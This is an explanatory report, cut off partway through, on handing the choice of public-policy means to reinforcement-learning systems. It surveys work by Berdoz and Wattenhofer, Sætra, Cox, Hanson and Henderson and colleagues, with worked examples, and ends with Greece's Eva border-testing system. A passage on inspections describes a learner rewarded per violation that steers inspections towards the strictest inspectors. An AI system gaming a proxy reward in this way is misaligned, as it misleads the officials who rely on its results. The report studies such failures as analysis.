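# Using reinforcement learning in government decisions: should machines turn political goals into actions?

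## What reinforcement learning is and what a government would hand over

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total score over time. An RL program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and firms now use RL to dispatch taxis and set prices. Some researchers propose that elected politicians set the goals of public policy and an RL system work out which actions best achieve them. This report calls that arrangement "delegation of means". The model on which nearly all RL rests is the easiest way to see what the system would need from a government.

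### The model

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state and the system picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the system receives its reward, a number. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 written $\gamma$, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. If each step is a year and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 100 next year counts as much as 90 today, and a reward of 100 in ten years counts as much as about 35 today.

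What the system learns is a decision rule, a mapping from situations to actions. To compare two decision rules, one asks how much reward each can expect to collect from a given starting state, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor. This is the value of the state under the rule:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the decision rule, $s$ is the starting state, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ periods from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes. The best decision rule has the highest value from every state.

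"Markov" means that the state must contain everything that helps to predict what happens next. A chess position nearly does, but the condition is much harder to meet for a society. When Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) described government as an MDP in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, their state had to include the condition of every individual and of the environment they live in. Their system also needs a world model, which predicts how society will change after an action. Real agencies see much less than the full state. In *Beyond Ads*, a survey of possible uses of RL and related methods in public agencies, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) expect many public problems to require a variant of the MDP in which the system observes only part of the state.

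RL researchers use "policy" to mean the learner's own rule for acting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this with the economist's sense, in which a policy is a tax schedule, a subsidy or a licensing requirement and forms part of the environment in which people make choices. This report uses "public policy" for a course of action that a government adopts and "decision rule" for what an RL system learns. In the economist's picture, the government's rule stays fixed while people adapt to it, but under delegation of means the learner produces the government's rule, and the people who respond to it become the learner's environment.

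### A bridge

Suppose a city looks after one bridge, which is either Good or Poor. Each year a Good bridge becomes Poor with probability 0.2, and while it is Good it costs nothing. A Poor bridge stays Poor until the city repairs it. Leaving it Poor costs 3 a year, in patching and detours. Repairing it costs 10 and makes it Good. The reward each year is the cost with a minus sign in front. (Henderson and colleagues use infrastructure maintenance as their running example, and Rawat uses a bus engine that a manager can keep or replace, so the bridge has respectable relatives.)

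Take the rule "repair when Poor", with a discount factor of 0.9. Write $V_P$ for the value of a Poor bridge and $V_G$ for that of a Good one. Then

$$V_P = -10 + 0.9\,V_G, \qquad V_G = 0.9\,(0.8\,V_G + 0.2\,V_P).$$

The equation on the right gives $V_G \approx 0.643\,V_P$, and substituting this into the one on the left gives $V_P \approx -23.7$. Under the rule "never repair" the city pays 3 every year for ever, which comes to $-3/(1-0.9) = -30$. So the city should repair. The same sums with other discount factors come out differently:

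| Discount factor | Value of a Poor bridge, "repair when Poor" | Value of a Poor bridge, "never repair" | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −23.7 | −30 | Repair |
| 0.8 | −15.5 | −15 | Neglect, narrowly |
| 0.5 | −10.9 | −6 | Neglect |

The steel, the traffic and the repair bill are the same in every row, so whether the city repairs its bridge depends only on the discount factor, which looks like a technical setting. A discount factor of 0.5 is extreme, since it halves the weight of anything a year away, but the decision already changes at about 0.81.

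Rawat describes two ways of treating the discount factor. Economists treat it as a fact about a person's willingness to trade the present for the future. RL researchers often treat it as a tuning choice, because it keeps endless sums of reward finite and helps the calculation converge. In the standard algorithm for solving an MDP, the guaranteed error shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ at each pass, so ten passes leave at most 35% of the initial error when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 0.1% when it is 0.5. A programmer who wants faster results therefore has a reason to lower the discount factor that is unrelated to the policy being decided. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, like the economists, appeal to preferences, and discount because people prefer immediate rewards. An engineer can't settle whether a state should share that preference when it builds things that will outlast most of its voters.

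The yearly cost of 3 is also open to question. If the city counts its own patching bill but not the time drivers lose, the figure is lower, and below about 2.4 neglect becomes the optimal policy even at a discount factor of 0.9.

The example so far has involved arithmetic but no learning. When somebody knows the probabilities and the rewards, and the problem is small enough, an older method called dynamic programming computes the best rule directly. In Rawat's simulations, it generally matches or beats RL wherever it can run. RL is for cases where nobody can write the probabilities down, or where there are too many states to go through. The learner then works from samples, each consisting of a state, the action it took there, the reward it received and the state that followed.

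For the bridge, the learner could keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, starting at zero, and after each year move the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards what it has just observed. One year of leaving a Poor bridge alone moves the estimate for leaving to −0.3, and one repair moves the estimate for repairing to −1. Leaving the bridge alone looks better at this point because the learner has observed the cost of the repair but none of the good years that follow. After enough tries of both actions, with a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates settle near −24.4 for leaving the bridge one more year and −23.7 for repairing it now. Because that gap is small and a repaired bridge stays Good for five years on average, the learner can learn very little from one bridge in a decade.

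The learner also has to keep exploring, which means choosing an action partly to learn its effect, even though another looks better at present. Exploring does little harm in a simulator, but on real bridges it means leaving some of them Poor to see what happens. Most RL systems therefore train in simulation, and their owners freeze the decision rule before using it, though Rawat also describes a hotel pricing system that kept learning from live sales. Governments would face a difficult choice between exploring in the real world and training in simulation. RL usually needs a great deal of data, and Henderson and colleagues doubt that simulations of public problems are accurate enough to train a system whose decisions will apply to real people.

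A simpler form of RL, the bandit, avoids some of this difficulty. A bandit repeatedly chooses among options to learn which gives the highest reward, without considering how each choice changes later situations. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Henderson and colleagues would use a bandit to decide which structures to inspect this year and full RL to draw up a maintenance schedule over many years. A bandit that scored each year by itself would compare a cost of 3 with a cost of 10 for the Poor bridge and leave it alone every year, as if the discount factor were zero. When one decision hardly affects the next, ignoring later effects does little harm, and a bandit has far less to learn than full RL.

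### Four kinds of system

Debates about "AI in government" tend to run together four kinds of software that differ in what they learn and from what.

Much government software follows fixed rules. Someone writes a rule, such as "repair any bridge rated Poor" or a formula for income tax, and the program applies it the same way every time. The program doesn't learn, so a bad rule stays in place until a person changes it.

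Predictive systems learn from past records to produce estimates, such as the chance that a bridge will turn Poor within a year. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use, estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend. An official or a fixed rule then determines what to do with the score. A high risk score for a bridge does not show whether repair is worth the money.

An RL system chooses the action itself, observes what follows and revises its decision rule. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, make a related distinction between automating and optimising. A machine automates when it carries out a public policy that people have already written, such as calculating tax returns. Delegating the choice of means involves optimising, in which the machine searches for the public policy that best serves a stated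 end.

AI agents built on language models are the newest development. They are trained partly with RL, so they can be confused with RL government, but their rewards usually don't depend on the results of policy. An AI agent carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use RL to improve it, with rewards based on people's comparisons of its answers or on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that passes its tests. These rewards do not measure whether unemployment fell. By the time a ministry uses the agent, its parameters have usually stopped changing, and it receives no reward based on the condition of the city's bridges. The agents that the United Arab Emirates is bringing into its administration are of this kind. Such an agent may still give good advice about bridges. It could also run an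 RL program as one of its tools, but then the program would be the part that learns from outcomes.

### Politics and administration

The idea that politicians should set the ends while somebody else finds the means is much older than computers. In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist and future US president, placed administration outside politics, which sets the tasks that officials carry out. He drew the line between "general plans and special means". The law that imposes a tax stands above administration, while assessing and collecting the tax belong to it. Wilson wanted administrators to have a will of their own in choosing the means rather than be passive instruments, and he compared a public that insists on a hand in everything to a householder who will not trust the cook with the ovens. But he thought this wide discretion was safe only if the public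 could see exactly which person held power and could praise or blame that person for its use.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1919) gave the other classic account of administrators in *Politics as a Vocation*. He argued that staff obey a ruler partly because they believe the ruler is legitimate, and partly because they want material reward and social honour. Weber also saw modern bureaucracy as rule by calculable, impersonal procedure. As Mökander and Schroeder retell his argument, such rule brings equal treatment and efficiency but also builds an "iron cage" that leaves individuals less room for their own choices. An RL system looks like a pure form of this calculating official, but salary and honour do not motivate it. Politicians direct it only through the reward they write and the limits they set, and Mökander and Schroeder point out that it assigns no value to anything else.

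### What could change hands

Mökander and Schroeder also illustrate the handover with a thought experiment, in which a country has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an RL system find the tax policy that does it. People still make three choices. They define the goal, for example as a mix of measures of income and wealth inequality. They decide which parts of tax policy the system may change: what to tax, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits. And they decide which data it may use. The system does everything else, trying out tax policies on the population, tracking how taxpayers respond and adjusting the policies continually. Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend this, and they say it would turn the population into experimental subjects.

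Actual research is more modest and has mostly stayed inside simulations, where the machine's output is closer to advice than to government. In *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated policymaker adjusts public support for solar panels once a year for 16 years. Its reward weighs new installations against public cost and penalizes changes of course from year to year. The designers chose these three weights and limited the system to levels of support that real schemes have used or plausibly could use. They also applied an economic discount rate to public spending, so somebody had to answer the bridge question there as well. In *Neetyabhas*, Deshkar, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2026) trained both policymakers and individual members of the public in a simulated epidemic. All their data came from the simulation, so a health ministry could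 not learn from the results alone what real people would do. In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used RL to search through combined models of the climate and the economy, which advisers now probe one hypothesis at a time.

Put together, the proposals cover a wide range of decisions:

| What the system would choose | What would raise its reward | Where the idea appears |
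|---|---|---|
| Which tax returns to audit | Unpaid tax that the audits uncover | Henderson and colleagues |
| Which food shipments and facilities to inspect | Violations found | Henderson and colleagues |
| Which neighbourhoods receive disease tests | Infected people found | Henderson and colleagues |
| When to maintain each bridge or pipe | Lower costs over the coming years | Henderson and colleagues |
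| How much to support solar panels each year | New installations, less public cost and changes of course | *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty* |
| What to tax, at what rates and with which exemptions | Lower inequality of income and wealth | Mökander and Schroeder |
| Tax rates and public spending as a whole | The combined welfare of the population | Berdoz and Wattenhofer |

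Henderson and colleagues also list benefit claims, where a system could pick out the disability claims most likely to succeed so that officials can approve them quickly.

Besides scale, the rows differ in how easily the goal can be measured. An audit office can count the tax it recovers, and a badly chosen audit wastes a few days of an inspector's time and frustrates a taxpayer. No office can count the combined welfare of a population, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer have to ask a sample of people how satisfied they would be in various predicted futures. They then merge the answers through a social welfare function, a formula that combines the welfare of many individuals into one number. The rows also fall on different sides of Wilson's line between politics and administration. Choosing whom to audit is administration in his sense, a special means to an end that the law has already fixed. Setting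 the tax rate is outside administration, because he placed the general laws that govern taxation above it. A machine that set rates would therefore have more power than his division allowed officials.

There are four main positions on delegating the choice of means to machines. Supporters would delegate it across much of public policy. A more cautious group would confine machines to narrow tasks with a measurable result, such as audits and inspections. Others reject the split between setting goals and choosing means, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom did long before RL existed, because they think choosing means is itself political. A fourth group thinks delegation endangers democratic control even when the machine works well. These groups disagree largely about whether anyone can write a political goal as a number to maximise, whether optimisation works on people who react to it,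 and who is accountable for the result.

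## The case for letting machines choose the means

Members of elected assemblies set tax rates and budgets with more data than they can read, and they have interests of their own. Supporters of letting machines choose the means think a machine could make these choices better. If they are right, a country that leaves the choice to people will end up with lower incomes, worse health or less of whatever else its voters wanted than it could have had. The Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) made this argument explicit in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* and tested it against objections from political theory.

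### A shallow defence

Sætra's argument has three premises. A society should judge public policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The society should then carry out the policies that best meet that standard. Finally, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic questions. Sætra concludes that AI should have the power to find and enact policies in those areas.

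The argument depends mostly on the claim about AI's ability, which Sætra assumes without trying to prove. He wrote in 2020 that AI could not yet support the technocracy he describes, and that readers could treat his paper as "null and void" until it could. His evidence that AI might become capable enough was mostly the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy.

To keep engineering out of the discussion, Sætra imagines that a society discovers a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns decisions. It far outperforms human experts in rigorous tests and has made no known major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Anyone who still hesitates to use it must have a reason other than bad results, and Sætra considers five such reasons.

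One objection goes back to Aristotle, who called humans political animals. On this view, people need to take part in politics to live well, so better policies might not make up for the loss of that role. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most citizens of modern states take little part in politics anyway. For them, a machine would replace a bureaucrat. He admits that a debate confined to fundamental values might not satisfy people who need to participate fully.

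People may also refuse to accept a government in which they have no part. But Sætra thinks a machine technocracy could make citizens more equal than any democracy has, because all of them would be equally free to debate society's direction and none would make policy. He expects more people to join a debate about values than one about tax schedules. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design the algorithm behind a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the participants had more say over the algorithm than Sætra's citizens would if they debated only values.

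A third worry is that machines have no morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra answers that this rule would also ban self-driving cars, automated loan decisions and even brake assistance. His answer defeats the case for a blanket ban, but a person can accept brake assistance and still object to a machine writing the tax code. Sætra himself argues that the real issue is which human is responsible.

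On transparency, Sætra says that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that they could judge a machine as they judge an economist, by results. The philosopher John Danaher had objected that existing opacity is no excuse for adding more. Sætra sets a lower standard. He claims only that the machine could improve on present arrangements, and he would accept it if efficiency rose and the rest of political life stayed as it was. Judging by results works best where results come quickly, and voters would learn very little about a rule for repairing bridges in one term of office.

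Sætra has the most trouble with accountability. Ministers answer for their officials because people assume that ministers control them, and he accepts that this assumption fails once machines form policy on their own. He suggests holding the system's makers legally responsible, or creating a human council to direct and supervise the machine. Few people could supervise it, so he makes educating the population a precondition. Rost (2026) raises a similar difficulty, arguing that theories of government have always assumed that governors and governed have comparable intelligence. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions for acceptable rule, and finds that it fails four.

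Sætra's conclusion therefore depends on several conditions. Humans must keep the power to decide democratically what they value and what a good society looks like. They could keep representative democracy but narrow its scope, or use technology to involve many more people directly. The system also needs supervision to detect bias and unintended effects, and a working backup in case it fails or the public wants to scale it down. He points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when models trained on normal behaviour stopped working well because behaviour had changed. He also warns that putting AI in power would partly give power to the companies that build it, usually for profit.

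If these conditions are met, the political objections look manageable. But to meet them, a society would need officials who can notice when a machine cleverer than they are has gone wrong.

### Muddling through, with a learning rate

Sætra assumes that machines will be able to solve political problems. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, gives a reason to expect that they could, which also counters an old argument against planning.

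In 1959 Charles Lindblom argued that administrators can't follow the textbook method of stating their goals, listing every option, predicting the results and picking the best. They don't know the options or the consequences, and they discover what they value only while choosing between actual policies. So they make a small change, see what happens and make another. Lindblom called this "muddling through" and thought it better than any other method for many complex problems.

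Cox points out that RL is also a form of muddling through, because the learner corrects its decision rule slightly after each reward. Under suitable conditions, these small corrections lead to the rule a planner with complete knowledge would have computed. Cox concludes that Lindblom was wrong to treat optimisation and muddling through as opposites, because muddling through is one way to optimise.

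The mathematical assurance holds only if the steps are small and the problem contains no irreversible choices or fatal outcomes that would stop the learner from trying again. A city can correct a bad parking charge next year, but it can't undo the demolition of a neighbourhood or deaths from an epidemic, so the assurance is weakest where mistakes do the most harm. Cox lists research on safe learning, which is meant to reduce this danger, including successes in fields such as helicopter control and power grids.

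Cox also answers only part of Lindblom's argument. For Lindblom, a policy is good if people agree to it, possibly for conflicting reasons, and it need not maximise anything. RL doesn't need a list of options or a theory of consequences, but it still needs a reward after every step. Cox accepts that when people's preferences differ enough, it may be impossible to define a single public good to optimise. But he is optimistic about groups that share at least some goals, and says that many of the differences between coordinating robots and solving social problems are "of scale rather than of kind".

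Cox's practical advice is for human organisations, and most of it would improve a ministry even if it bought no software. He says agencies should record what they expect a policy to do and compare it with what happened, which they often fail to do. They should run experiments when they don't know what works, and keep the people who choose policies apart from those who evaluate them, as some RL systems use one network to act and another to judge the action. In some systems with several learners, each learner changes its rule quickly when it does worse than expected and slowly when it does better. Cox thinks a similar habit could protect teachers and nurses from new reforms introduced before anyone has assessed the previous ones.

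### Bets and better managers

Goals can be separated from means without a machine. In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson proposes doing this with markets, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and check it afterwards, while speculators would bet on which policies will raise it.

Suppose the welfare measure stands at 100 and parliament is considering a new rail line. Traders buy and sell claims that pay according to the measure some years later. One market applies if the government builds the line and another if it does not, and the organisers cancel all trades in the market that does not apply. If the price is 104 with the line and 101 without it, the traders collectively expect the line to help, and the government builds it. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so people with good information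 have a reason to reveal what they know.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson explained that democracy combines two systems, one for gathering values and one for gathering information. He thinks it gathers information badly, so he would replace only that part. His first version of the idea dates from September 2000. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through thirty-three design issues and adds the argument that people who recommend policies because statistical studies suggest they will raise GDP should, for consistency, be willing to take similar advice from a market. Supporters of RL can likewise argue that a government that already follows an economist's model needs some reason to refuse a better predictor. The economists Jan Tinbergen and Ragnar Frisch had drawn a similar line between goals and means decades earlier, using equations rather than bets.

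A speculator can use judgement and experience from elsewhere to form a view about a rail line that nobody has built, whereas an RL system needs samples from the world or from a simulator. But markets and RL systems both depend on the welfare measure. If representatives leave clean air out of it, neither traders nor an RL system will be rewarded for protecting it.

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ozzie Gooen focuses more on the people at the top of organisations than on the choice of policies. A few managers and officials have far more influence than everyone else, and recent political and business failures show much room for improvement. AI is also progressing much faster than most other tools for improving governance. Gooen therefore hopes that people and AI together can meet standards that no human organisation meets, such as "99.99"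 reliability against corruption or lying.

Gooen offers that figure as an aspiration, not a measurement. He also claims that the risks are mostly manageable, but this assumes reasonable people are putting the systems in place, which is a large assumption about organisations that need help with corruption. He would start with AI companies, since they could develop the tools and regulators could give them incentives to do so. He thinks such tools may even be necessary to keep those companies working in the public interest. His argument supports machine assistance at the top of organisations, and a reader could accept all of it without agreeing that machines should choose public policies.

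### Replacing the election

Sætra and Hanson both leave the goals to voters and their representatives. Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a more radical system. In the caption to a figure comparing democratic and autonomous governments, they write that "Transparent elections must be replaced with reliable alignment mechanisms." Alignment here means that the system does what is good for society. Their system works from citizens' own ratings of predicted futures, so no politician would need to translate citizens' wishes into goals.

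If elected politicians set the goals, they can set them badly or tilt them towards their own supporters, but voters can remove them. If the system instead asks citizens directly how satisfied they are, politicians no longer stand between citizens and the goals, but voters also lose the chance to remove anyone. Somebody would still have to choose the formula that combines the answers and the list of actions the system may take. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, would give up the division between goals and means altogether by letting AIs revise moral beliefs as well, because they might otherwise lock in those of the twenty-first century.

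In their conference slides, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce the role of government "in theory" to predicting the effect of each course of action and selecting the one that maximises social welfare. They put this into an MDP whose reward is the expected welfare of society in the next state, and they call it a social MDP. To get welfare from individual satisfaction they use a power mean. If $u_i$ is the satisfaction of person $i$, which they call utility, and there are $N$ people, then

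$$W_q = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

The number $q$ sets how much the welfare of badly-off people counts. At $q = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash social welfare: multiply everyone's utility together and take the $N$th root, so that one very low value drags the result down. At minus infinity only the worst-off person counts, which they call the egalitarian rule. Consider three citizens and three possible policies:

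| Public policy | Utilities of the three citizens | $q = 1$ | $q = 0$ | $q = -\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Each value of $q$ can select a different policy from the same set of citizens' answers. Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive this family of formulas from conditions they consider reasonable, for example that everyone's answers count equally and that society prefers whatever every member prefers. These conditions leave the choice of $q$ open, and it depends partly on which comparisons between people are possible. The average makes sense only if a unit of satisfaction means the same for everybody, and the geometric mean only if statements such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" are meaningful. If people can only rank outcomes, none of these formulas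 can be used.

An agent is aligned, in the paper's definition, if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future welfare, with later welfare discounted. Since nobody could achieve this exactly, Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker standard. A decision rule $\pi$ is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any state $s$,

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} \mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s) - \varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

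Here $\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted welfare that society can expect under the rule. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far the rule may fall short of the best possible one, and $\delta$ is the maximum probability that it falls short by more. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rule must come within the tolerance at least 95% of the time. The requirement is probabilistic because the system consults a random sample of citizens and uses a random sample of predicted futures.

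Berdoz and Wattenhofer then prove that such a rule exists if the world model is accurate enough, by describing a procedure that finds one. For every available action, the procedure draws possible next states from the world model and asks the sampled citizens to rate them. It repeats this from each of those states, and so on up to a fixed depth. Then it takes the action with the best total. This is planning with a model and not RL in the strict sense, since they rule out exploration on a real society.

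### How good the model must be

The theorem measures a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and grows as they separate. If $p$ gives the true probabilities and $\hat p$ the model's, a good enough decision rule exists whenever, for every state and every action,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}{8\,\Delta U^2}.$$

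If $\Delta U$, the distance between the highest and lowest possible utility, is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, discounted welfare can vary over a range of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With a tolerance of 1, a tenth of that range, the right-hand side becomes $0.1^6/8$, or about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the error in any predicted probability to about 0.025 percentage points.

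The bridge has a 0.2 chance of turning Poor in a year, and the model would have to put that chance between about 0.1998 and 0.2002. To estimate it by counting with a standard error of 0.0002, a city would need records of about four million bridge-years. The theorem requires this accuracy in every possible state of society and for every action the system might take, including actions no government has ever tried.

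The requirement also tightens quickly as the future counts for more. In each row below the tolerance is again a tenth of the possible range:

| Discount factor | Tolerance | Largest permitted divergence | Largest error in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $7.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 1 | $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.025 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 10 | $1.25 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00025 percentage points |

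So the guarantee is easiest to obtain for a government that hardly cares about the future.

This doesn't prove that machines can't govern. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that falls well short of it may still lead to good decisions. If the city wrongly believed that the bridge had a 0.3 chance of turning Poor, it would miss the condition by a wide margin but would still correctly decide to repair it at a discount factor of 0.9. It would switch to neglect only if it put the chance above about 0.32. But a government with a rough model loses the guarantee, so it can't know in advance that the system will do well. That is a serious loss for Berdoz and Wattenhofer's purposes, because they want proof of alignment before the system takes power.

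Even with a perfect world model, the calculation is enormous. Consider an example with two possible actions at each step, ten million citizens, the average as the welfare function and the other numbers as before. For a rule that always meets the tolerance, the paper's formulas require looking 66 steps ahead, drawing about 1.2 billion predicted states for every estimate of the reward and consulting 99.6% of the citizens. The tree of futures has more than $10^{700}$ branches, and each consulted citizen would have to rate the states along them. These sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer hope that later work will find a less demanding procedure.

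Their proof does not cover the egalitarian rule, which considers only the worst-off person. There may be just one person that badly off, and a random sample of 100,000 from ten million people would miss that person 99% of the time, so a government following this rule would first have to find them.

The theorem also assumes that nobody is born, dies or emigrates, that people's preferences never change, and that a given level of satisfaction means the same today as in twenty years. The welfare function must be known and fixed. The system must see the full state of society and choose from a finite list of actions, and the citizens it consults must be able to evaluate an entire predicted society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge most of these limitations and say it is unclear how to model changing preferences at all. They report no experiments, even simulated ones, so the paper offers no evidence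 of how the procedure performs when an assumption fails.

### Blocking the worst actions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that such rules could be a primary tool of government, because the rules would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They suggest a more modest use for the same mathematics, in which another system, perhaps one built on a language model, proposes actions and the planner blocks those that look destructive.

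A destructive state is one from which even the best decision rule can't bring expected welfare up to a chosen floor, $\omega$. A government that sold every public asset to pay for a year of festivals might enter such a state and still score very well that year. To avoid this, the planner estimates the long-run value of each action and permits it only if the estimate exceeds the floor by a safety margin. The margin grows when the world model is less accurate or the samples are smaller. If no action passes, the system stops.

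This allows the world model to be much less accurate. With the same numbers as before and a floor halfway up the possible range, the safeguard can still approve some actions if the bound on the model's errors in probability stays below about 2.25 percentage points, roughly ninety times the earlier limit. Above 4.5 points, it blocks every action, however low the floor is. A poor model therefore makes this government passive, which is safer than making it reckless, but a country in an epidemic can't wait for the model to improve. Sætra's requirement of a human backup would apply in that situation.

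On their project page, Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe the safeguard as making any agent's decisions verifiably non-destructive. The definition in the paper is weaker, because it only requires the average over possible outcomes to meet a floor. Suppose long-run welfare ranges from 0 to 10 and the floor is 5. An action with a 60% chance of leading to a state worth 9 and a 40% chance of permanent ruin at 0 has an average of 5.4, so it counts as safe. A government could rule out such gambles by limiting the probability of ruin directly, but it would then have to decide how small a chance of ruin is acceptable, and for what gain.

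## The case for using it only in narrow, measurable tasks

Berdoz and Wattenhofer need a safeguard against ruin because their system would run a whole country. A more cautious group avoids most of that danger by limiting RL to smaller tasks. They would use it inside public agencies for decisions that officials make thousands of times and whose results can be measured soon afterwards, such as which passenger to test for a virus. Politicians and senior officials would still make the other decisions. Unlike the more ambitious proposals, this one can draw on evidence from real people, at Greece's borders, in an Indian health programme and among job seekers in Jordan.

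### What agencies already do

The US Environmental Protection Agency can visit only a fraction of the plants it regulates. It exploits what it already knows when it returns to known polluters, and explores when it visits plants it knows little about. Henderson and colleagues point out that many agencies already strike some balance between the two, through random sampling or investigators' intuition, without writing the rule down.

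Supporters think that replacing hunches with a written rule could help an agency. It might find more violations with the same staff, and an inspector general can examine the rule and the data behind it, which is hard to do with a hunch. The agency can also adjust the rule as results come in. People disagree about when to assess the impact of a government algorithm. Some want the assessment before an agency adopts the system, to prevent avoidable harm, while others want it afterwards, because nobody knows the effects until the system runs. A system that makes some of its choices at random produces evidence of its effects as it runs, so an agency could start small and use that evidence to decide whether to expand the system or shut it down.

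But Henderson and colleagues don't think an agency can buy such a system ready-made. Many of these methods have worked well in online advertising, where a firm shows an advert, soon learns whether anyone clicked and tries again. The researchers use the term "advertisement fallacy" for the assumption that the same methods will work unchanged in government.

### Where the advertising methods break down

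An agency usually has several goals at once, unlike an advertiser, who mostly wants clicks. The EPA has to catch the worst polluters and also estimate how many plants break the rules overall. Inspections aimed at suspects give a poor estimate, because if 60 of 100 suspected plants fail, that doesn't mean 60% of all plants would. One remedy is to give every plant a known chance of a visit and weight the results, so that a violation at a plant with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. But good estimates take many inspections. US budget guidance from 2018 recommended that agencies estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a simple share of cases, that takes about 1,070 random checks if the true rate might be near half, or about 380 if it is near 10%, and the agency can't aim any of them at suspects.

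Results also arrive late. Brazil's federal audit office, the CGU, used a lottery to choose which local governments to audit for corruption, and researchers have estimated that a predictive model would detect nearly twice as much corruption. But an audit can take years, and the office must choose all of next year's audits before it gets any results. Large governments probably take longer to audit than small ones, so a learner that updated on results as they arrived would be trained mostly on small towns.

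When results arrive, they may be wrong. Two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, and researchers have found similar variation in inspections of workplaces, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants. If an occupational safety agency rewarded a learner for each violation found, the learner would direct more inspections to the districts with the strictest inspectors, even if the workplaces there were safe. To avoid this, it would have to estimate both how strict each inspector is and how dangerous each workplace is. Henderson and colleagues say that agencies shouldn't use these algorithms blindly for inspections until the algorithms can do this.

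A learner's choices also determine what data it gets, so early bad luck can keep it from ever finding the better choice. Suppose plant A breaks its pollution limits in half of all years and plant B in nine years out of ten. If the EPA inspects each plant once, there is a 5% chance that it finds a violation at A and none at B. Without exploration, a rule that always inspects the plant with the higher average number of recorded violations will then visit A forever, because A's average can never fall back to zero and B's stays at zero until someone inspects it again.

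Government agencies face a legal difficulty that advertisers hardly face. US courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Lawyers still debate how far that standard applies to algorithms, but on one reading a decision must rest on sound causes rather than on a correlation that predicts well. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a medical model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them faster. The system that the US Social Security Administration uses to pick out promising disability claims could have the same problem. If the agency found that the system relied on a factor the law forbids, deleting that factor might not be enough, because other entries in the file could carry the same information.

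Rules can also change. When Congress amends the food safety law, importers may have to report different facts, and a model trained on the old forms may lack the inputs it needs. Because so much can go wrong, there is a good case for using the simplest method that will do the job. One US public health jurisdiction chose a plain bandit algorithm to allocate COVID-19 tests, partly because a simpler method is easier to check.

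### Testing at Greece's borders

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists with far fewer tests than arrivals. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built a system nicknamed Eva to allocate the tests, which they describe in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. The Greek government used it at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva sorted travellers into types and estimated the share of infected people in each, using only test results from the previous 16 days. It could have used age and sex to define the types, but in practice it used only country and region.

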